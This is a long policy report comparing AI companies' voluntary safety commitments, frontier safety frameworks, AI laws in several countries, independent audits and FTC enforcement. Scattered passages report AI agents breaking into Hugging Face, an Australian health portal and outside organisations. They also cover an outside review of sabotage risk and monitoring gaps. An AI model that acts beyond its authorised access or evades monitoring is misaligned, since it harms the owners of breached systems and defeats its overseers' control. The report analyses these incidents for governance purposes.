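OpenAI scored highest, with more than four-fifths of the available score, while the average was only a little over half. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), an industry body for safety research, each scored at least 60%, so the other ten companies must have averaged less than half.

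Part of that gap probably comes from differences between the companies' businesses. The 2023 text was aimed at developers of large general-purpose models, and companies such as Adobe and Salesforce have less reason to test whether their products could help with biological weapons. But they signed the same kind of promise and could have explained which parts didn't apply to them.

The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, so the other five averaged about 54%.

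### What public evidence can't show

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence. Some of those 11 companies may protect their weights well without saying how, since security teams have good reasons not to describe their defences. Wang and colleagues consider the silence a problem in itself. They argue that a company that makes a public promise should disclose how it keeps that promise, in a form that others can verify.

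A company's score can also be too high, because it earns credit for a published policy whether or not its staff follow it. OpenAI had the highest score in 2025, but in the summer of 2026 its agents broke into Hugging Face and an Australian health insurance portal. According to Duball, The New York Times later reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before the Hugging Face attack. Those concerns were in company emails, so a score based on public documents could not have reflected them at the time.

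Other scorecards have the same limitation, though they cover different questions. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, published a new edition of its *AI Safety Index*. A panel of outside experts graded eight developers on 35 indicators, using public material and the companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five, including Meta and xAI, a D or D-. No company got higher than a D for its plans to keep control of AI far more capable than people.

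These grades depend heavily on what the graders think a company ought to do, and the institute has its own view on that, which a company might reasonably reject. The 2023 study is less open to this objection because it compares companies' actions with promises they signed.

The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, from a group led by Stanford researchers, measures only how much developers disclose. Its average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. The researchers changed some questions and added companies, so the two averages aren't fully comparable. Even so, the fall is hard to reconcile with the sixth commitment of 2023, to publish what systems can and can't do.

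### If this capability, then that safeguard

The Seoul commitments asked each company for a safety framework, which is more exact than a list of good practices. The framework lists dangerous abilities, the level at which each would become alarming, and the safeguards the company must have in place once a model reaches that level. Some governments now legally require large developers to publish such a framework, but companies still decide most of the content.

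OpenAI calls its version the *Preparedness Framework*. The April 2025 edition tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Each has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model is at the High level in cybersecurity if, for instance, it could automate an attack on a reasonably well-defended target from start to finish. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it releases a model at the High level. At the Critical level, meant for unprecedented dangers, it also needs safeguards during development.

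Under the rule, OpenAI staff test the model and write up what it can do. A group of employees then reviews the results and the proposed safeguards, and makes a recommendation. The company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees the decision.

In February 2026, OpenAI treated a release as High in cybersecurity for the first time. The release was GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI had no proof that the model had crossed the threshold but couldn't rule it out, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution. One of them was Trusted Access for Cyber, the vetting scheme that later became Daybreak. The access tier was therefore partly a safeguard required by an if-then rule.

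The Midas Project argued that the framework also required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, and that OpenAI had released this model without them. OpenAI replied that the passage was ambiguous and that it would clarify the text. It said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that combined High cyber ability with the capacity to work alone for long periods. OpenAI may well have meant that, but it was interpreting its own rule when it had a product ready to launch.

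### How a company rewrites its own framework

Companies also change the rules themselves. OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so its promise depends partly on how careful its competitors are. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

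Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of September 2023 has changed more. In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4 under stricter security rules, Anthropic narrowed those rules so that they no longer had to stop certain employees with access to the systems that handle the model's weights from stealing them. Anthropic published the change, and few security experts would expect a young company to stop a determined insider. But the timing made it look as though Anthropic had lowered the standard to one it could meet.

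Anthropic made a larger revision in February 2026. The original policy had committed the company to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safety measures. The third version no longer committed Anthropic to pause regardless of what its rivals did, and it separated what the company would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the world may end up less safe.

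The argument has some merit, but it applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. The company had also signed the Seoul text, which set a condition under which signatories would not develop a model at all. Outsiders had seen the pause as the part of the policy that would require a sacrifice from Anthropic, and the company removed it as competition intensified.

In exchange, the new version added regular risk reports, in which Anthropic explains how dangerous it thinks its models are and why. Outsiders review some of these reports. Readers of any revised framework should check three dates, which companies rarely list together: when the company changed the rule, when its next model came out, and when it last met the old rule.

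### An outside review of Anthropic's risk report

METR reviewed part of one of those reports in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, for example by sabotaging work they had access to.

METR's best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had said, mostly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic damage. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or to the training meant to align the models. Limited capability will stop being a reason for reassurance as models improve, and Anthropic has released stronger ones since July.

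METR was more critical of the evidence, judging the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one, so a low risk estimate from those methods is only weak reassurance.

METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and they led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A score for that monitoring based only on published documents would have been too high.

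Anthropic deserves some credit for giving a critic access to unflattering material and letting the critic publish. The companies that hire auditors by 31 December could agree to the same terms, but neither the accord nor the December dates require them to show auditors material they would rather withhold, or to let the public read the results.

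## Which guardrails are required by law?

Lawmakers in Europe, Asia and three American states have made some of AI companies' voluntary commitments legally binding. The laws differ widely in whom they cover and how large the penalties are, and several important dates have changed.

Under some of the laws, who must comply depends on how much calculation went into training a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. California's threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP. The EU's strictest duties start at a tenth of that.

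| Law | Who must comply | Main duties | Who checks | Largest fine | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Developers that offer such models in the EU | Documentation; for the most advanced models, also risk assessment, security and incident reports | The European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Formal questions since August; no reported fine |
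| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents | The state's emergency office and attorney general | $1 million per violation | In force since January; no reported penalty |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers, much as in California | Much as in California, with faster incident reports | A new office in the state's financial regulator; the attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for a repeat | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
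| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Companies that develop or offer AI in South Korea | Notices and labels; risk management for sensitive uses and the largest models | The science ministry | 30 million won, about $20,000 | In force since January; no fines for at least the first year |
| China's generative AI measures | Services open to the public in mainland China | Security assessment, registration and control of illegal content | The Cyberspace Administration of China and other agencies | Depends on which other law the company broke | In regular use since 2023 |

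A developer with $20 billion a year in revenue could owe the EU up to $600 million, or 11 days of revenue. California's $1 million fine equals 26 minutes of revenue, and South Korea's maximum equals about half a minute. The American fines apply to each violation and could add up, but a company of this size could probably treat them as a business expense. It might worry more about the publicity, or about an order to take its model off the market, which the EU can issue but California can't.

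### The EU's two levels of duty

According to the law firm Steptoe, the AI Office treats a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language or turn text into images or video. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes from the abilities of the most advanced models. The Commission can also classify a model below this threshold as posing systemic risk.

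The European Commission's *Article 53* page sets out what every developer of a general-purpose model must do:

- keep technical documentation, including test results, and give it to the authorities when they ask;
- tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the material used in training.

A developer that releases a model's weights under a free and open-source licence does not have to provide the documentation or the information for other companies, unless the model poses systemic risk.

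Developers of systemic-risk models have four more duties, listed on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page. They must test the model, including by attacking it, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks. They must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". They must also protect the model and the machines it runs on from intruders. American companies promised in 2023 to guard their model weights and then disclosed very little about how they did it, but in Europe the AI Office can now ask them how they do it.

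The Act doesn't specify which tests to run or how much risk is acceptable. A code of practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail, and developers can rely on it to show that they comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI are among those that signed, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Meta announced that it would not sign. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign still have to meet the Act's requirements and convince the Commission that their own methods are adequate. Companies that sign may also get lower fines, because the Commission must take commitments under the code into account when it sets fines.

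Models already on the market before August 2025 have longer to comply, generally until August 2027, according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

### The AI Office's first questions

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, get access to a model to test it, order a developer to reduce a risk, restrict or recall a model, and impose fines. The Commission says its first choice is to hold informal "technical compliance dialogues" with developers and keep these powers in reserve.

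After holding back for three weeks, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is well placed to know because his firm represents model developers in the EU. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, counts more than 30 recipients but dates the letters to 1 September. The AI Office called each letter a "simple request for information", but a company can be fined for answering with incorrect or misleading information, under the European Commission's *Article 101*.

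OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, and one of Anthropic's gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026, cited in Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the first requests to developers of the most advanced models covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

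The companies may have a defence. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", and lawyers told reporters that this puts internal testing outside the AI Office's authority. The Act is the strictest AI law in force, but if the lawyers are right, it doesn't cover the most serious AI incident of the year.

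Article 55 also gives the Commission some support. It requires developers to address systemic risks that stem from a model's *development* as well as from its sale and use, which would mean little if the rules covered nothing before the sale. The timing also helps the Commission, because OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that broke into Hugging Face, to the public on 9 July, the day the attack began. The exemption fits the other model better, since OpenAI hadn't released it.

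By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

The Commission will probably not fine a model developer soon. The Act requires it to adopt procedural rules for such fines, and these were still a draft in October (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). Under the draft, the Commission would have five years to impose a fine, and any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. Before fining a company, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the company's answer. A fined company can challenge the decision in the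 EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

Staffing is another constraint. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect. That is about one for each company that received a letter. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). The duty to report incidents is supposed to prevent that, but it is unclear whether the duty applies to tests.

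### Labels, banned uses and a postponement

Since 2 August 2026, EU law has required chatbots to tell people they are dealing with AI. Companies must also label deepfakes and mark AI-generated content in a way that software can detect. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to add these marks. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026).

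If the furniture shop sells to customers in the EU, its chatbot now needs such a notice. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Office supervises systems whose provider also made the underlying model, along with those built into very large online platforms and search engines, while national authorities handle most of the rest. The AI Office would therefore not check the shop's chatbot. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the EU's 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would be the single point of contact. The other 19 may have had no one to enforce the coming requirement.

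The Act also bans some uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine, including social scoring, emotion recognition at work and school, and building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet. The ninth ban, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, has applied only since 2 December 2026. The fine for a banned practice can reach €35 million or 7% of turnover, the highest in the Act.

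This last ban is unusual because it comes close to requiring technical guardrails by name. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, introduced it. A company breaks the law if it sells a system intended to make such images, or if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get them from its system and it hasn't taken "reasonable and adequate" measures to prevent this. The regulation's introduction gives examples, including refusal training, content filters, usage restrictions and "runtime prompt guardrails".

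Measures such as filters must match the state of the art and prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely, even when users try to evade the measures. The introduction limits this requirement to evasion "without significant technical modification". A developer of an open-weight image model is therefore less likely to be in breach if a skilled user retrains the model to remove its refusals, though the developer may still have to take reasonable corrective steps after learning of misuse.

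The same regulation postponed the rules on high-risk systems. It moved the date for uses such as hiring, credit and exam scoring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI built into regulated products such as machinery from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The *Article 113* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists both new dates. The postponed rules include Article 14's detailed requirements for human oversight.

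Lawmakers said they delayed the requirements because the technical standards on how to comply were late, as were the national bodies meant to assess the systems. Forcing companies to meet requirements that nobody had yet spelled out would have been expensive and perhaps pointless. But people rejected for a job or loan by an AI system will wait 16 months longer for the protection. Some may wait even longer, because systems already in use on the new date are generally exempt until their makers significantly change the design.

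### What California counts as an incident

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. They must publish any material change to the framework, with the reasons for it, within 30 days. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. These developers must also publish a report on each new frontier model before releasing it. The law bars false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

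Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must report it to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law defines these incidents narrowly, including loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model is included only if the model uses it to get round its developer's controls, it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

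Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and California's SB 53 did not cover the attack. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called that a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the attack it asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The request was good publicity for a company in trouble, but it also gives legislators an admission that the current law is too weak.

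Employees might tell the state about dangers their company doesn't report. SB 53 forbids developers to punish staff who report a catastrophic danger, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes how late amendments narrowed the group it protects. The final text covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who sees something alarming would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

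New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. It closely follows California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and it creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Illinois has since enacted a law on frontier models too. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, groups the three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

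### Why the states let developers write their own rules

SB 53 requires a developer to state what safety measures it will take and then take them, but it doesn't set a level of safety those measures must reach. Suppose one company promises to keep a dangerous model off the market until outside experts have tested it for three months, and another promises a week of testing by its own staff. If the first company releases its model after two months of testing, it breaks the law, even though it has tested far more than the second company, which complies after a week.

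The developer has to explain how it takes account of recognised standards and good practice, which limits what it can write. But it can later weaken its own commitments if it publishes the change and a justification. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its promise to pause training would have been lawful on those terms.

In 2024, California's legislators passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm and to be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them, and that it could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones. He then asked a group of academics for advice.

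Their report in June 2025 recommended transparency first. Senator Scott Wiener based the new bill on the group's approach, which his office called "trust, but verify" in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The reasoning was that experts still disagree about how to measure a model's dangers, so a statute that fixed a test in 2025 might require the wrong one by 2027. If companies have to publish their methods and report their accidents, the state can learn what works before it requires any particular method.

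This is a reasonable way to start when so little is known, but politics also shaped the law. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that California weakened its law after lobbying by the technology industry. Legislators removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030, which would have provided much of the law's verification. New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million. Before signing the act, Governor Hochul negotiated the removal of that ban and cut the maximum fine to $3 million.

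The lawmakers' plan also depends on the state learning from what companies publish. A narrow definition of an incident undermines that plan, because the state collects no evidence from accidents that companies don't have to report. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect how California implements the law to affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

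The EU has a milder form of the same problem. Developers who follow its code of practice decide for themselves how much systemic risk they will accept, though they must justify the decision to the AI Office. In an open letter in November, three advocacy groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, complained that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. Uuk reported that they want the EU to be able to check claims about things like test results and computing power. Unlike California, the Commission can test a model itself and order changes if it disagrees with the developer.

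### Small fines in Seoul, pass marks in Beijing

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must tell users in advance when a product uses generative AI or AI for a "high-impact" purpose, such as medical care, hiring or lending, and must label generated content. Companies that offer high-impact AI also need a plan for managing risks, a way to explain results where technically possible, and people to supervise the system. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and report to the science ministry.

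The Korean law covers more kinds of business than California's, but its penalties are light. Companies can be fined up to 30 million won for failing to notify users, ignoring an order to correct a problem or, if they are large foreign companies, having no representative in the country. The government promised not to impose fines for at least a year, so until 2027 at the earliest, the law works mostly as a set of official instructions.

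China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public but not to research or internal use. A service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before launch. More than 600 services had registered by late 2025. Regulators can order a company to fix or suspend a service. They can also impose fines under older laws, which can reach 5% of a company's turnover for serious misuse of personal data.

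China also sets a pass mark, which California's law does not. In 2024 the country's cybersecurity standards committee published a test for companies to use in their security assessments. A service must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer. The second limit stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything.

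The Chinese test is precise, but much of it concerns political content, and the questions a chatbot must be willing to answer include some about China's political system and history. A model could pass the test and still help an agent break into another company's servers.

Chinese regulators enforce their rules. In June 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China announced that it had dealt with more than 3,500 rule-breaking AI products in the first stage of a campaign against AI misuse. No Western regulator has acted on that scale. But the agency writes many of the rules, grants the registrations and runs the campaigns, and a company has little chance of challenging it in an independent court.

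China still has no general AI statute. The government listed one in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but then adopted narrower rules instead, such as mandatory labels on AI-generated content, in force since September 2025. On 3 November 2026 the state planning agency announced that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for a system's whole life cycle, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'*. The agency gave no date for a law.

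### Washington against the states

The United States has no general federal law on AI, but Congress has passed laws against particular harms. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including AI fakes, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. No federal statute requires a developer to test a frontier model or report an accident.

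The Trump administration has tried to stop the states from filling that gap. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposal to discourage states from regulating AI for several years. Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 against state AI laws that his administration considers too burdensome. In it, he directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, directed the Commerce Department to list them, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that have them. He also asked for a bill that would replace state laws with a national standard but leave some subjects, such as child safety, to the states.

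The order can't repeal a state law. Under the American constitution, Congress can override state law by statute, which lawyers call pre-emption, and courts can strike a state law down, but the president can do neither alone. SB 53 took effect on schedule three weeks after the order, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act just over a week after it.

Supporters of pre-emption have a fair point about the cost of following 50 different laws, particularly for small companies. That argument is weaker against the state laws on frontier models, which are very similar and cover only a handful of very large developers. A federal statute that cancelled the state laws without replacing them with federal duties would leave frontier developers with only their voluntary promises.

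Some bills would create federal duties. Mills reported that senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on 24 September 2026 to set up a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A 30-day violation could cost $7.5 million, well above California's maximum for a single violation. The AI Kill Switch Act is also still before Congress.

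Bills that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. They may then be easier to pass, because the Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, partly over voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Uuk. But Trump can veto them, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber.

### Canada's stopgap and Australia's ten guardrails

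Canada and Australia both put the word "guardrails" on official documents, and both then had trouble making them compulsory.

In August 2023 the Canadian government consulted on "Canadian Guardrails for Generative AI", a voluntary code for companies. It published the final version that September under a different title. Companies that signed, such as the Canadian developer Cohere, promised to assess risks, test for bias and weaknesses, make AI-generated content detectable and have people monitor their systems. The government intended the code as a stopgap until Parliament could pass the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which the government had introduced in June 2022.

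Canada's Parliament never passed the bill. It would have set fines of up to C$25 million or 5% of worldwide revenue for the most serious offences, but it left most of the important definitions to later regulations, and critics objected that nobody could tell which systems it would cover. The government proposed long amendments, but the bill was still in committee when Parliament was suspended in January 2025, which killed it. The stopgap stayed in place. Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first AI minister in May 2025, signalled that he wanted lighter rules and would not bring the bill back unchanged. Canada has since turned to diplomacy and proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI.

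Australia published its ten guardrails in September 2024 as a voluntary standard for organisations that develop or use AI. They are mostly instructions to managers. An organisation should:

1. make someone accountable for AI;
2. manage its risks;
3. protect its systems and data;
4. test models and monitor them in use;
5. make sure people can intervene;
6. tell users when they are dealing with AI;
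7. let people challenge decisions that affect them;
8. share information with suppliers and customers;
9. keep records;
10. consult the people its systems affect.

On the same day, the government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses and for the most capable general-purpose models. The first nine were nearly the same as in the voluntary version. The tenth replaced consultation with an assessment to show that the organisation complied, the kind of check the voluntary version lacked.

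Australia's proposed mandatory guardrails never became law. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended pausing them until the government had worked out where existing laws fell short. In October the government replaced the ten voluntary guardrails with six "essential practices". Its National AI Plan, published that December, dropped the mandatory guardrails and relied on existing laws and regulators, with a new AI safety institute to advise them. Australia's binding codes on age-restricted material stayed in force, but they deal with what children see and don't cover the actions of AI agents.

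Then an OpenAI agent breached the Medicare portal, and the Australian government learned of it about three months later. By November 2026, the government was planning a crackdown on AI, according to Information Age. The 2024 proposal would be an obvious place to start, since it already covered general-purpose models and would have required developers to test and monitor them. But none of its ten headings mentions reporting breaches to the government. Australia would need to add that duty, with a deadline in hours or days, to avoid another three-month delay.

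## What does a voluntary promise lack that a binding rule has?

Australia's voluntary guardrails and its proposed mandatory ones differed less in wording than in what could happen to an organisation that ignored them, so a reader can only partly tell from a rule's wording how binding it is.

### Six elements of an enforceable standard

Suppose the furniture shop adds a line to its website: "Independent experts check our chatbot." A customer who gets a wrong answer about returns could hardly show that the shop had broken this promise, because it doesn't specify who checks what, or how often. A standard that someone could enforce against the shop would have six elements:

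1. a named party, meaning a particular company or a class of companies defined clearly enough that each knows whether it belongs;
2. a duty precise enough to fail, such as testing 300 answers about returns every quarter;
3. a measure of compliance, such as 98% of those answers matching the returns policy;
4. an independent checker with access to the chatbot and its logs;
5. a consequence, such as a fine or compensation for misled customers;
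6. protection from unilateral change, so that the shop can't lower the target to 80% after a bad quarter.

A careful company can supply the first four by itself. It can't easily supply the last two, because if it is free to withdraw its promise, it can do so before any penalty applies. It needs somebody else, such as a court or a customer with a contract, to enforce the promise.

### Independent audits under the accord

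The September 2026 accord, California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice all deal with outside checks on AI developers, so they can be compared on this duty.

The heads of six companies signed the accord, so it is clear who made the promise. Each company must "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether its controls are "operating as intended", according to the text in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. A company without an auditor at the end of December will clearly have broken its promise, but the accord sets no deadline, minimum scope or frequency for the audit itself.

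The accord also sets no measure for a company's controls, so the company decides what they are intended to do. If it intends its monitoring software to read one agent session in a thousand, and the software does that, the controls are operating as intended.

The accord provides for an auditor but, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*, doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then give them a favourable report. It could also agree to leave the biggest risks out of the audit, and customers might mistake its narrow findings for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai's description of the text is accurate, though she runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits, and stricter rules on who may do this work would probably help her business.

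Nobody has announced a penalty for breaking the accord, and nothing in it prevents a signatory from leaving.

### Independent audits in California and the EU

SB 53 is a law, but it doesn't require an audit. A large developer's framework must describe its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. But the developer chooses the wording, and the attorney general would struggle to prove that a company had broken a promise to "consult outside experts where appropriate".

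Signatories to the EU code must have qualified, independent evaluators test a systemic-risk model unless the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been assessed, or the company searched early for evaluators and found none suitable. The code gives a public call lasting 20 working days as an example of such a search. The AI Office can also test the model itself. A company can withdraw from the code, and the AI Act does not explicitly require outside evaluators.

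| Element | September 2026 accord | SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named party | Yes, six signatories | Yes, large developers as the law defines them | Yes, the companies that signed |
| Precise duty | Only to hire an auditor by 31 December | No, unless the developer writes one for itself | Mostly, with two exceptions |
| Measure of compliance | No | Only the developer's own framework | Partly; it covers the quality of the tests, but the developer decides how much risk to accept |
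| Independent checker with access | An auditor, with independence and access undefined | No auditor and no routine state inspection | Outside evaluators, and the AI Office behind them |
| Consequence | None announced | Up to $1 million per violation | Indirect, through fines under the AI Act |
| Protection from unilateral change | No | Partly; a developer can rewrite its framework if it publishes its reasons | Partly; a company can't rewrite the code but can leave it |

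The voluntary accord contains an audit provision that California's binding law lacks, but nobody can enforce the accord. The EU code comes closest to a full standard because it is a voluntary document attached to a binding law.

The code's evaluators mainly test how dangerous a model is, while the accord's auditor checks whether the company's controls work, so a company could do well on one and badly on the other.

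### Who pays the auditor?

In all three cases the developer chooses any outside assessor and normally pays them. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that this matters a great deal. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the state regulator to change this arrangement for some of 473 plants. The regulator assigned auditors to those plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate reports.

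Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were above it. Auditors under the new arrangement were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants they audited also cut their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a good report.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors. Measuring dust in a chimney is also far easier than judging whether a company would notice a misbehaving agent. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A flattering report is harder to expose when nobody agrees on the right measurement. The accord's signatories could still copy the method by paying into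 a common fund and letting somebody else assign the auditors.

### When a broken promise becomes a deception

Under American law, a company can be liable for breaking a public promise it made voluntarily. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions.

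The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception, but once it obtains an order, the company has a specific duty, someone checks its compliance, and it faces a heavy penalty for violations. For example, the FTC accused Facebook of telling users they could keep information private and then sharing it. Facebook settled, and a 2012 order forbade it to misrepresent its privacy controls. In 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion over charges that it had violated the order.

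In mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had sent subpoenas, which are legally enforceable demands for evidence, to Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations. The inquiry had begun that summer. The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, October 2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models.

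The FTC can use a subpoena to compel a company to hand over internal documents, which none of the researchers who scored companies on their 2023 commitments could do. If a company told the public that it monitored its agents closely while its staff were writing emails about gaps in the monitoring, the FTC could find both the public statement and the emails. A subpoena is not an accusation, and the FTC may find nothing to charge.

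It is hard to tell how much the administration wants the FTC to do. Duball noticed that when President Trump listed agencies that would catch people misusing AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the FTC. Andrew Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman in 2025, is also a vice chair of the task force following up on the accord, according to Stan. Such ties could help officials enforce the accord's promises, or make it easier for a company to negotiate its way out of enforcement.

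Deception law also perversely gives companies a reason to make vague promises. It is much easier to prove that a company broke a promise of "an outside audit every March" than a promise to "take safety seriously". A company that promises nothing can't be accused of breaking its word, though the FTC could still call its conduct unfair.

### Investors and customers

A company that sells shares to the public has to describe its risks to investors, who can sue over false statements that matter to the price. According to Duball, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it could face "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and that autonomous models could increase the potential for harm. If a prospectus also stated that an independent auditor had found the company's controls effective, the directors would want to be sure it was true. But securities law compensates investors for losses on their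 shares and doesn't help outsiders whose systems the company's agent has broken into.

A business customer can get better protection by writing the promise into a contract. A bank that builds its chatbot on a rented model could insist on a completed audit each year, the right to read the report, and the right to leave without a fee if the audit or the report is missing. These terms would supply nearly all six elements, but only for the bank. Desai advises buyers to ask who carried out an assessment and what it excluded. The furniture shop could ask the same questions, but it has to accept the developer's standard terms.

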